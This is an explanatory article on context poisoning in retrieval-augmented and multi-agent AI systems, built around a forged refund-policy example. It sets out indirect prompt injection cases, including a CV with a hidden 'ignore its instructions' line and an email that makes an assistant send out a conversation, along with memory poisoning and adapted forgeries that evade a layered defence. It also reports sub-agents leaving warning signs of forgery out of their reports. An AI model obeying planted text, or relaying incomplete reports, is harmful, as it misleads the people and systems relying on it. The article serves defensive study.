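# Context poisoning as a risk in retrieval-augmented and multi-component AI systems

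## How an AI system assembles the text its model reads

Context poisoning is the corruption of text that a language model reads while it works, when later outputs or steps rely on that text. It can be deliberate, as when someone plants a forged document where a company's assistant will find it, or accidental, as when an assistant writes a wrong conclusion into its own notes and reads it again a week later. Researchers disagree on how broadly to define the term, but the text in question reaches the model after training. In most commercial products, this text includes far more than the user's question.

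A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The context is everything in the sequence at the start of a call: the developer's instructions, the user's message, and any documents, tool results and saved notes that other programs have put there. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. If an assistant seems to remember a customer, some program has pasted a record of that customer into the context. Anyone who can change the pasted text can change the answer without altering the model.

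### One question through a retrieval system

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant whether they can still return a kettle they bought ten weeks ago. The model was probably not trained on the shop's current refund policy, so the shop uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches the shop's documents and gives the model the results to base its answer on.

Most of the work of retrieval happens before a question arrives. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the usual steps in its engineering guide *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*. A program splits each document into chunks of at most a few hundred tokens. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, and a database stores the results. When the question arrives, the system converts it to a vector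 too and fetches the nearest chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation for a hosted service of this kind, lists default settings of 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 shared with the next chunk, and at most ten results per search.

"Nearest" often means highest cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector d, the score is q·d / (|q||d|), which depends only on the angle between them. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% with no keyword in common, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%, although it shares more words with the question. The score reflects subject matter and does not indicate whether a passage is true, current or written by someone authorized to write it, so a forged refund policy may score as high on a question about refunds as the genuine one.

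Vector search can miss exact strings such as error codes, so many systems add a keyword search, often using the BM25 formula, and merge the two lists of results. A re-ranking model can then score the merged results against the question. Anthropic's engineers used one to narrow 150 chunks to 20. When they combined these steps with short explanatory notes that a model wrote for each chunk, the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 fell from 5.7% to 1.9%. These steps select text for relevance, so they would not keep out a forged document about refunds when a user asks about refunds.

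The explanatory notes are needed because a chunk is separated from the text around it. Anthropic gives the example of a line from a financial filing about revenue growing 3% over the previous quarter, which names neither the company nor the quarter. In the shop's case, a paragraph from page four of a document is retrieved without the "draft, not approved" banner on the first page. OpenAI's service identifies the file each result came from, and developers can attach up to 16 labels to a file. A chunk can therefore keep its provenance, a record of where the text came from and who could have altered it, if someone arranges for it.

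Finally the program pastes the winning chunks into the context next to the instructions and the question, and the model writes its answer.

### Tools, memory and sub-agents

Classic RAG searches once and then answers. In newer designs, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) call these designs agentic RAG in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a structured survey). The search engine becomes one of several tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a request in a set format. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context. A model that works in a loop with tools is called an agent. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide tools into those that fetch information and those that change something, for example by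 sending an email or running a command.

Mishra and colleagues formalise the loop. Let M be the working memory at step t. If the agent retrieves an observation o, the new memory is M ∪ {o}. If it reasons to an interim conclusion c, the new memory is M ∪ {c}. The policy then chooses the next action given the whole of M. Text from a stranger's web page and the model's own inference are therefore added to the same memory by the same operation, and every later action depends on that memory. Real systems also prune and summarise the memory to save space, which may remove a bad observation or the good one that contradicted it.

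Working memory is lost when a session ends unless something saves it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps notes that the model writes for itself and loads them at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a slightly different design, in which the model creates files in a directory and reads them back on demand. Other systems store past experiences as vectors and search them, which Mishra and colleagues liken to RAG over the agent's own history. In all of these systems, output from one session becomes input to later ones.

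Large tasks often go to several agents. An orchestrator divides up the work, and each sub-agent does one part and reports back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent saves its plan to memory, because its context gets truncated beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent starts sub-agents that search in parallel, then combines their condensed findings. A separate agent then matches claims to sources. These citations show where a claim came from, but not whether the source is reliable. Human testers noticed that early versions of the system consistently chose web pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative documents.

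According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude Code's machinery, a parent agent passes a sub-agent a single prompt string and gets back only its final message. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the parent's conversation. Searches, tool results and file contents stay inside the sub-agent. This is useful to developers because a sub-agent can go through dozens of files without cluttering the main conversation, but the parent agent then makes decisions from a report about evidence it has not read. Claude Code scans the returning message for certain suspicious patterns, such as imitations of the system's own control tags, and defuses or flags them, but it never removes or rewords the sub-agent's text. A false statement in ordinary prose would not match any of those patterns.

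### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

The best-known way to exploit this process is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if its user or developer had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart whatever the input. A language model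 does not make this distinction, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

Developers label the parts of a context with tags for the user's message, tool output and so on, but the labels are tokens too. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), the problem is that sources with different levels of trust end up in one token sequence that the same layers process. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

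A formal version of the claim comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. The first layer of a model gives each token a fixed vector, so the word "refund" gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Now imagine an ideal observer who sees only a model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether the text was trusted or untrusted, with both equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

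P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted texts never produce the same representation and 0 if their distributions are identical. At a TV of 0.9 even the ideal observer errs 5% of the time. For the first layer the overlap is obvious. In deeper layers each token's representation has absorbed information from its neighbours, including the tags, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap instead of proving one. Their theorem therefore denies a guarantee and gives no failure rate. It also leaves out designs that enforce separation from outside, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or an ordinary program that decides which actions to allow.

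Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured what happens in those deeper layers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside tags that marked it as the user's words. In this conversation, how the text sounded affected the probe's result more than how it was tagged. This is only one conversation in one model, but Ye and colleagues report the same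 pattern in others. They also found that the degree of role confusion the probe measured predicted which injected commands an agent would follow.

A forged refund policy contains no command, only a false statement in a place meant for accurate information. Kim and colleagues therefore list "malicious data injection" separately from indirect prompt injection. The difference matters for defence because a model that perfectly separated data from instructions would correctly classify the forged policy as data but might still base its answer on it.

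### How this differs from corrupting the training data

Training-data poisoning is an older concern than context poisoning. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an attacker inserting corrupted examples into a model's training data, either to lower the model's overall accuracy or to change particular predictions. The damage is then in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it is present wherever the model is used, and removing it may require retraining. Corrupted context doesn't change the weights and affects only the systems that read it. It takes effect as soon as they read it, and an investigator can in principle find it in the logs. Deleting the source helps, provided the content hasn't already been copied into a summary or saved note.

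The access an attacker needs also differs. Someone outside a company may be able to place text in an email or on a web page that the company's agent will open, without access to any model's training. Kim and colleagues class this as an external threat. They class direct tampering with an agent's memory or model as an internal threat, which requires much more access. An outsider can affect the agent's memory without that access if the agent reads a bad document and saves a conclusion from it.

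### Compound AI systems and risks of combination

Matei Zaharia and colleagues named these assemblies "compound AI systems" in a 2024 essay. *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, by Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, uses the term in the same way, for systems of multiple interacting components such as models, retrievers and external tools. Banerjee and colleagues describe a typical one as a four-stage pipeline: preparing the query, retrieving, generating a draft, and checking the draft before the user sees it.

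Testers can find a component risk by examining a single part of the system. For example, they can discover that a model follows hidden commands by testing the model alone. A compositional risk arises from how the parts fit together, and tests of each part alone can miss it. Banerjee and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated access to neighbouring rows of memory, and the electrical disturbance flips bits in the model's stored weights. They also point to evidence that models with privacy protections can leak data when combined with other software.

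A test of the model and the document would reveal some context poisoning, such as a forgery good enough to fool any reader. In the more interesting case, every component does its job. A retriever returns the most relevant passage, a sub-agent summarises it accurately, an orchestrator acts sensibly on the summary, and a memory stores what it receives. Each component would pass its own test, but the shop would still pay out money it does not owe.

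### A forged refund policy

The shop's real policy allows refunds for 30 days, but a forged document that allows 90 days gets into its document store. When the customer with the kettle writes in, the orchestrator sends a sub-agent to look up the rule. The sub-agent finds the forgery and reports that refunds are available for 90 days. The orchestrator issues the refund and saves the note "Refund period: 90 days." A week later, another customer asks about a toaster, and the assistant relies on the note and issues a refund without searching.

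| Point in the chain | What could expose the forgery | What is missing from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into the store | The uploader's identity; the lack of any approval | Banners and neighbouring pages; the uploader's name, unless a label carries it |
| Retrieval | The genuine policy turning up beside the forged one | Every passage below the cut, perhaps including the genuine policy |
| Sub-agent's reading | Odd dates, wording or missing references in the text | The text itself, since only a summary goes up |
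| Orchestrator's decision | A look at the original file; a fixed payment rule outside the model | Any visible link between the refund and the document behind it |
| Saving to memory | A comparison of the note with the official policy | The source, the date and the fact that one report was the only basis |
| Reuse a week later | A fresh search before paying | The forgery itself, if staff have deleted it in the meantime |

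A sub-agent's summary can leave out signs that a file is forged. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records among genuine files. Each forgery predated the record it claimed to correct and lacked the reference line that every genuine record carried. In Claude Code, a strong model that opened the files itself pointed out the missing provenance in 180 of 180 trials. When it sent a cheaper model to read them, that model's report mentioned the problem in 96 of 180. For a different forgery, presented as a senior archivist's annotation, the figures were 179 and 55. The experiment did not randomise what the sub-agents included, so it cannot establish how much harm the omissions caused. However, an orchestrator that never opens the file can learn of these signs only from the sub-agent's report.

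Some systems also screen what they save to memory. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes two defences in the company's office assistant. Classifiers strip malicious input from content before the system saves it, and a further check compares each explicit request to save something with the user's intent. Both address planted instructions. The note "Refund period: 90 days" contains no instruction and is useful to an assistant that handles refunds, so it would probably pass. Microsoft attributes the power of attacks through memory to the time between exposure and effect. In the shop's case, that week also makes the second refund harder to trace, because the only search that retrieved the forged file is in the log of another customer's conversation.

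## Competing definitions of context poisoning

Whether the shop's second refund counts as context poisoning depends on the definition. The orchestrator wrote the false note itself, based on a sub-agent's report, and nobody attacked the assistant's memory. In 2025, engineers were using the term for cases in which an agent's own output misled it, with no attacker involved. Security organisations then gave almost the same name to a family of attacks. Anyone comparing experiments or incident counts needs to know which definition the researchers used, because the standard example under one may not count under another.

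### A game-playing agent that misled itself

*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) introduced a new family of models and gave Gemini Plays Pokémon as an example of the complex agents that people could build with them. In this system, the model plays a Pokémon video game, exploring a large map, collecting creatures and working through a long series of tasks. The agent's context included a section for its goals and a summary.

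The model occasionally hallucinated a false statement about the state of the game. If the statement got into the goals or the summary, the model continued to treat it as fact. The Gemini Team called this "context poisoning" in a passage quoted in Drew Breunig's *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025). They wrote that the misinformation could take "a very long time to undo" and that the model could become "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals". Breunig adds that an agent with a poisoned goals section would develop nonsensical strategies and keep repeating itself in pursuit of a goal it could not achieve.

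Recovery might be slow. Suppose an agent's goals include fetching a key from a house, but the game contains no such key. The agent searches the house, finds nothing and reads its goals again. The key is still listed, so searching the next house seems reasonable. Meanwhile, the summary records the search. If a later step removes the key from the goals, the model may put it back because the summary still describes an agent looking for it.

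The Gemini Team's passage describes one agent in one game and gives no rate, so it shows that the failure happens but not how common it is. The team also observed, anecdotally, that the same agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. This is a different problem because it comes from the length of the history, which could be entirely accurate, whereas even a short context can be poisoned.

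### Any error that the model keeps using

Breunig's June 2025 blog post generalised the definition from the game to all agents. Under this definition, poisoning happens when "a hallucination or other error makes it into the context" and the model then refers to it repeatedly. The error can come from any source, so a forged policy, a misread invoice or the model's own bad guess would all qualify if later steps keep using it.

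Breunig distinguishes poisoning from other ways a long context can go wrong. "Context distraction" is the Gemini agent's tendency to repeat its own history. "Context confusion" comes from superfluous material, even if that material is accurate. In one test, a small Llama model failed when researchers gave it descriptions of 46 tools and succeeded when they gave it 19, although the longer list fitted comfortably into its context window.

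The last of Breunig's categories, "context clash", covers material that contradicts other material in the same context, and it overlaps with poisoning. Breunig's example is an experiment by researchers from Microsoft and Salesforce, who took benchmark questions and revealed the details over several messages instead of all at once. Scores dropped by 39% on average. The researchers attributed the drop to the models trying to answer too early and then relying too heavily on their own wrong answers, which were still in the conversation. Breunig classifies this as clash, but a wrong answer that stays in the context and misleads later ones also meets the definition of poisoning. The forged refund policy would belong to both categories if the genuine policy were in the same context.

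Read strictly, the requirement of repeated reference also excludes errors that influence only one decision. If the shop's assistant reads the forgery once, pays the first customer and saves nothing, that is not poisoning, even though the shop has lost the price of a kettle. The requirement suits a game, where the agent can recover from one bad move and the damage comes from making the same move for hours. It suits payments and deletions less well, because a single mistake may be irreversible.

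### Security catalogues add an attacker

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The ATLAS entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) covers adversaries who manipulate the context of an agent's language model to influence its answers or actions. According to the entry, this lets the adversary "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". The definition excludes an agent that confuses itself, as Gemini did, because there is no adversary.

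MITRE's *Memory*, one of the technique's two forms, concerns changes that carry over into future chat sessions. Many assistants let users add memories in conversation, for example by asking the assistant to remember a preference. An attacker who can get text into the conversation can therefore add memories too, either directly or through indirect prompt injection. The planted memory may be an instruction, such as to leak private conversations, or it may serve the attacker in another way, such as by manipulating the user.

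MITRE's *Thread* concerns a single chat thread, which may span several sessions. The attacker introduces "malicious instructions" that affect the rest of the thread. Someone who has stolen a user's access key could add them directly. Larger context windows make the problem worse because an old message stays in the context for longer. Threads can also have several participants, so if an agent is active in a shared Slack channel, one person's malicious message can affect how it later deals with everyone else.

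The difference in wording between the two forms matters for the forged policy. The memory form can include planted text that is not a command, but the thread form mentions only instructions. A plain false statement in a thread would meet the general definition, because it manipulates the context, but would match neither form.

MITRE ATLAS covers planted documents in a separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099). The adversary places content on the victim's system where one of the agent's tools can retrieve it, and may write it to match common queries. False or misleading information qualifies, with or without prompt injections, and its effect does not have to last.

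The shop's forged file and the refund for the kettle are clear cases of AML.T0099. The refund for the toaster is harder to classify. It came from a poisoned memory, but MITRE describes context poisoning as something an attacker does by prompting the model, either within a thread or to add instructions or preferences to its memory. The forger only left a file in a folder, and the assistant turned it into a memory without being prompted to.

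OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking security risks in web applications, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025. The sixth entry, ASI06, is called "Memory & Context Poisoning". In the launch announcement, OWASP characterised it by its delayed effect, writing that memory poisoning "reshaped behaviour long after the initial interaction" (OWASP, 2025).

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's two leaders, gives a fuller description. Adversaries poison "RAG stores, memory, or context windows to plant false knowledge", to bias an agent's reasoning or trigger hidden behaviour across sessions or agents. The stores include summaries, cached state and any output the agent saves for its next steps. The agent then treats the manipulated information as true in later tasks. This description covers both the forged file and the note, because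 it requires only that false knowledge be planted, whether in a document store or a memory.

An overview slide labelled "Release Candidate" calls the entry "Memory & Context Injection", whereas the slide on ASI06 uses "Poisoning" instead of "Injection". "Injection" refers to how harmful content enters the system, and "poisoning" to what remains there afterwards.

An earlier draft of ASI06 contained something closer to Breunig's idea. In September 2025 Joshua Beck, a contributor to the entry, submitted a text for it to OWASP's public repository. The resulting draft, *ASI06*, included a category called "Cognitive Drift" for slow, unintended divergence between an agent's memory and the real world. Its examples were hallucinated details in summaries of conversations, stale vectors that retrieve the wrong passages, and agents that confirm one another's summaries. Gemini's imaginary goals would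 fit this category. The draft also included an attack scenario in which someone corrupts a customer service system's shared memory with incorrect refund policies, which other agents then consult.

Sotiropoulos's description of ASI06 four months later mentions only adversaries. His slides do cover accidents under ASI08, "Cascading Failures", where a single fault or malicious event spreads through connected agents. In his example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack because it hallucinated or someone injected an alert, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network. But the slide's explanation of how such a cascade works repeats the ASI06 account of poisoned context and memory almost word for word. This version of the list therefore covers an accidental error once it spreads from agent to agent, but has no obvious place for one that misleads only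 the agent that made it.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, distinguishes forms of context poisoning by how long they last. It revised a list that the company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, first published in April 2025. The earlier version already contained memory poisoning and "cross-domain prompt injection", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. The revision added "session context contamination", in which "an adversary introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's reasoning" later on, without any single step triggering a safety control.

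That last condition is new. Suppose a finance agent reads an email early in a session saying that a supplier has changed banks. Many steps later, the agent pays one of the supplier's invoices. The email contains no command, the invoice is genuine and the agent has permission to pay it, so a filter that checks one step at a time has nothing to flag. Microsoft's red team therefore recommends monitoring the whole session and warns that testing the model alone will not reveal this failure. This is close to the idea of a compositional risk, but Microsoft's definition refers to a series of steps, all of which a single model could take.

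### The same ground in OWASP's list for language models

OWASP also maintains an older list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August 2026 and mapped its entries to ATLAS and to the agentic list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten categories, and none is called context poisoning. The closest in name, "hidden context exposure", concerns leaks of information in the context, such as system instructions meant to be hidden from users.

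Several other entries cover the material. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by the security training company HackerDNA, the prompt injection entry includes poisoned wiki pages, tool responses and lines in long-term memory. "Data and model poisoning" can happen during training or when a system creates embeddings or retrieves documents. "Vector and embedding weaknesses" covers similarity search wherever it supplies text to a model, including in agent memory, and many attacks in this category work even if the retrieved text contains nothing malicious. "Misinformation" covers output that is wrong but credible enough for a person or another agent to act on.

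The forged refund policy could fit at least three of these headings. It is data poisoning because of where it enters the system. It also exploits the embedding layer if its author wrote the text to rank first in a vector search, and the answer the customer receives is misinformation. Data poisoning is probably the best match, but HackerDNA describes it as harmful behaviour "baked in rather than injected at runtime", which fits corrupted training data better than a bad file in a document store.

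OWASP's work on language models makes some allowance for accidents. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the previous edition, attributed harm to "malicious actions (intentional or unintentional)". An unintentional action is not usually malicious, but the phrase seems meant to cover careless uploads as well as deliberate ones.

### Where the definitions differ

| Definition | Is an attacker required? | Must the corruption persist? | Is false information enough? | Which stores count? | Must it affect more than one component? |
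|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5* | No | Often slow to undo | Yes | The agent's goals and summary | No |
| Breunig | No | Long enough for repeated use | Yes | Anything in the context | No |
| MITRE, context poisoning (AML.T0080) | Yes | Yes, through a thread or into later sessions | Unclear: the thread form mentions only instructions | Saved memory and chat threads | No |
| MITRE, tool data poisoning (AML.T0099) | Yes | No | Yes | Anything an agent's tools can retrieve | Only a tool and the agent that uses it |
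| OWASP's ASI06, as Sotiropoulos describes it | Yes | Yes, into later tasks | Yes | Context windows, memory, summaries, document stores, cached state | No, though it may spread between agents |
| Microsoft, session context contamination | Yes | Yes, into later steps of the session | Yes, if it biases later reasoning | The context that builds up during a session | No, but it must affect later steps |

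The last column bears on whether context poisoning is a risk of composed systems. None of these definitions requires the corruption to travel from one agent to another, and the original example, the Gemini case, involved one model and its own notes. Context poisoning could therefore be classed as a component risk. But the Gemini case also required some arrangement for feeding the notes back to the model. A tester who gave the model single questions, each with a fresh context, might notice that it sometimes hallucinated, but would never see it spend hours acting on a hallucination. The definitions therefore don't settle the question, and one has to examine each case to see whether tests of the separate parts would have exposed the problem.

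Disagreement over whether context poisoning requires an attacker partly reflects people's professions. Security teams want to know who can write to a store, and they have good reason to treat deliberate corruption separately from accidents. An attacker can choose wording that common queries will retrieve, and can try again after the store is repaired. Accidental errors aren't targeted or repeated in this way, so their frequency is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve.

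A false refund period does the same damage whether a fraudster planted it or an employee typed it by mistake, and investigators may not know which. If the definition requires an adversary, they have to establish intent before they can classify the failure. Several remedies in OWASP's draft of ASI06 can be applied without knowing the intent. These include recording the source of every memory, keeping old versions and rolling back to an earlier state, although the draft reports no trials of them. It seems better to define the failure by what happens to the context and to record separately whether anyone caused it on purpose.

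### Is it only prompt injection under another name?

A sceptic could argue that the term "context poisoning" adds nothing if it only describes the result of a successful prompt injection. The security catalogues offer support for this view. Both forms of context poisoning that MITRE lists occur through prompt injection. On OWASP's site, a co-leader of ASI06 uses the phrase "persistent prompt injection" for MemoryTrap, a flaw that the co-leader and other Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. According to HackerDNA's summary, OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection covers any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

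The forged refund policy is the simplest counterexample. It contains no command, and the assistant that relies on it is applying the policy in the document store, as its developer intended. If prompt injection means that a model obeys planted instructions, this case is not prompt injection.

If "prompt injection" covered the forgery because the developer did not intend 90-day refunds, it would also cover an outdated policy that nobody remembered to delete and an employee's typing error. The term would then mean any bad input, and it would no longer help engineers identify one specific weakness, the blurred line between instructions and data.

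The reverse case is an injection that has no lasting effect on the assistant. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who sends a company an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks an AI assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant follows the instructions and sends the attacker the full conversation and earlier attachments. The damage is serious, but if the employee then closes the session and the assistant has saved nothing, no corrupted information carries over to the next session. Sotiropoulos files this example under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", and not under ASI06.

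OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, the article about MemoryTrap, makes the same distinction. It argues that such a case belongs to ASI06 because the corrupted context remains available and can shape later planning and tool use, not merely because the model once saw something malicious.

Persistence is a less clear boundary than this suggests. If the employee keeps the session open and asks for help with something else, the hidden text may still be in the context, and MITRE's thread form would apply if the text continued to affect the assistant. The same attack could therefore count as context poisoning or not, depending on whether the employee closed the session. Under a definition with no persistence requirement, the original theft would also count, because the assistant's reply depended on corrupted text. In that broad sense, every successful indirect injection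 poisons a context for at least one call, but many poisoned contexts involve no injection.

Many real attacks are likely to combine the two. Suppose the shop's assistant opens an email with a hidden instruction to save a 90-day refund period to memory. Following that instruction is the prompt injection. The saved note is false but contains no instruction, and it then works the same way as the note the assistant wrote after reading the forged file. Microsoft has separate entries for the two stages but observes that one successful injection can be enough to plant a memory that persists into later sessions.

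The two stages also need separate fixes. If the shop's engineers block the email but leave the note, the assistant will keep granting late refunds. If they delete only the note, the assistant may write it again the next time it opens the email.

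## Formal results on combining components

A forged policy costs the shop money only if the search retrieves it, the sub-agent treats it as genuine, and the false rule appears in the report that the orchestrator acts on. Experimenters can measure how often each step happens. Theorists have tried to work out what those rates imply about the whole system, and what follows if each component passes when tested separately.

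### The arithmetic of a chain

The retrieval rate is the share of cases in which the search fetches the corrupted material. The adoption rate is the share of those cases in which the model that reads the material believes it, and the relay rate is the share of adopted cases in which the model passes it on. The chance that corruption reaches the end of the chain is the product of the three:

P(reaches the end) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved) × P(relayed | retrieved and adopted),

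where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the search fetches the forged policy for 80% of refund questions, the sub-agent believes it 60% of the time it reads it, and 98% of those beliefs get into the report. These figures are invented, but they give 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.47, so the forgery would determine nearly half the reports. If the report then passed through five more agents that each relayed it 98% of the time, the total would still be 43%. A long chain gives little protection when each agent faithfully repeats what it receives.

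The formula always holds if each rate is measured only on cases that passed the previous step. In practice, one team may test the search engine while another hands forged documents directly to the model. Multiplying their results assumes that the failures are unrelated. For example, out of 100 forgeries, the search might fetch 80, the sub-agent might believe 60 if it read them all, and the report might include 98 if they were all believed. If the 60 believable forgeries are all among those fetched and relayed, 60 reach the report. If the search misses 20 of the believable ones and the report omits another 2, only 38 do. The three rates are therefore compatible with any overall success rate from 38% to 60%. The higher end seems more likely if a forger copies the wording of the genuine policy, because this could make the file easier to find and easier to believe.

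Assuming that components fail independently can make a layered defence look much stronger than it is. If three checks each miss 10% of forgeries independently, only one forgery in a thousand gets past all three. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with three layers: screening documents on entry, re-ranking search results by trust, and comparing answers from three vendors' models. Against a known attack on questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, the defence cut the success rate from 79% to 1%. When the researchers adapted the forgeries to evade the first layer, all 500 test documents got past it. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. The other two layers relied on the same retrieved passages, so a context full of forgeries misled both. Agreement among the three models reached 96% in tests where the attack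 succeeded almost every time.

A component may also behave differently in a system because another component has changed its input. For example, an orchestrator writes its sub-agent's instructions, so a tester who writes different ones may get different results. Wang and Mannby compared a weaker model's failures when it read the files alone with the failures of a system that delegated the reading to it. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted one kind of forgery on 22 of 180 facts when it worked alone, and the system failed on 20. Only five facts were in both groups, so the system failed on 15 facts that Haiku had handled correctly by itself.

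Two unrelated lists of those lengths would share 2.4 facts on average. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the lists shared 20 facts, compared with 14.2 expected by chance. This was the only statistically significant excess. In a third configuration, the reader had 136 failures and the system had 75, and the lists shared 57 facts, compared with 56.7 expected by chance. Some of the difference between the reader's and the system's failures may be ordinary variation between runs of the same model. Either way, testing the reader alone was a poor guide to which facts the system would get wrong.

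### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proved that compositional risks can arise in systems described by their capabilities. A capability is something a system can do, such as looking up a customer or issuing a refund. A rule S → T means that a system with every capability in the set S also gains those in T. If S has two or more members, the rule is a conjunctive dependency. In Spera's example of an assistant that books a trip to Paris, booking the flight requires both a price comparison and a visa check.

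The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is the set reached by applying the rules to A until they add nothing new. A designer chooses a set F of forbidden capabilities, and A counts as safe if cl(A) contains none of them. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets, A and B, can have an unsafe union.

The smallest example has three capabilities, u, v and f, and one rule, {u, v} → {f}, where f is forbidden. An agent with only u or only v can't reach f, so each is safe alone, but together they can reach it. In the shop, u could be reading customers' records, v sending email to outside addresses, and f sending customers' records to outsiders.

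The failure requires a rule with more than one precondition. If every rule had a single precondition, anything the two agents could reach together, one of them could already reach alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied this kind of escalation for decades. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) contains a similar theorem about skills, which are add-on abilities for agents. Every skill in a safe combination is itself safe, but a combination of safe skills can be unsafe. A reviewer who vets skills one at a time therefore misses what an agent can do only when it has several.

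Spera calls architectures that check only their components "structurally incomplete", which is right if it means that such checks cannot guarantee safety in general. The theorem does not show that any particular system is unsafe, however, and the problem does not arise in a system where no conjunctive rule leads to a forbidden capability. Checking a combination is also not hard once someone has written down the rules. Spera gives an algorithm that computes the closure in time proportional to the size of the rule list, and *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) relates the problem to Datalog, an established language for querying databases. It is harder to write a complete list of rules for agents built on language models, because their developers may not know everything the agents can do.

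Another of the paper's theorems, that a new capability adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one, fails on this same three-capability example. There, v adds only itself to an empty set but adds both itself and f to a set that already contains u. Spera's performance guarantees for greedy algorithms, which add one capability at a time, depend on this theorem and so lack a valid proof. The result about unsafe combinations does not depend on it.

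Spera also measured how often conjunctive dependencies occur, and reports them in 42.6% of "real multi-tool trajectories". That is 383 of 900 records from two public benchmarks, ToolBench (47.4%) and TaskBench (36.5%). The paper describes four datasets, but the results for the other two are still marked "pending". An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a sample by hand largely agreed with each other, but their agreement does not show how many dependencies the rule missed or wrongly identified. More importantly, the 42.6% figure does not estimate how often combinations are unsafe, because it counts all joint dependencies. Most of these may be as harmless as needing a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

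Applying the theorem to context poisoning requires treating "the 90-day rule is in the orchestrator's context" as a capability, although a false sentence is not ordinarily one. It also requires assuming a combining rule, under which this capability and the ability to issue refunds together lead to a refund the shop does not owe. The forged file cannot issue refunds, and an orchestrator that had read only the genuine policy would refuse this one, but the shop loses money when the orchestrator reads the forged file and acts on it. This fits Spera's pattern if the orchestrator always acts on the forged rule. If it does so only some of the time, the combining rule needs a probability, and Spera leaves such rules to future work, noting that correlated ones are harder to analyse.

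Spera's capabilities are also permanent once gained. *Safety as Computation* (2026), a follow-up on customer-service dialogue, explicitly assumes this kind of monotonicity. Corrupted context is less stable, because a later search may retrieve the genuine policy and correct the error, or a summary may drop the forged rule. Adding a component can therefore make a poisoned system safer, whereas in Spera's model adding capabilities can never make an unsafe set safe. For example, a shop's system could be safe even with a sub-agent that accepts every forgery, if a separate payment program enforced the 30-day limit. The theorem gives engineers a reason to test combinations, but they need experiments to find out whether a particular combination spreads or stops corruption.

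### A guarantee from counting passages separately

Theory can offer a guarantee for one narrower problem, in which an attacker controls a few of the retrieved passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for this case called RobustRAG. In an ordinary RAG system, a single forged passage can affect how the model reads the others. RobustRAG gives each passage to the model in a separate call and then combines the answers, so one poisoned passage can corrupt only one answer.

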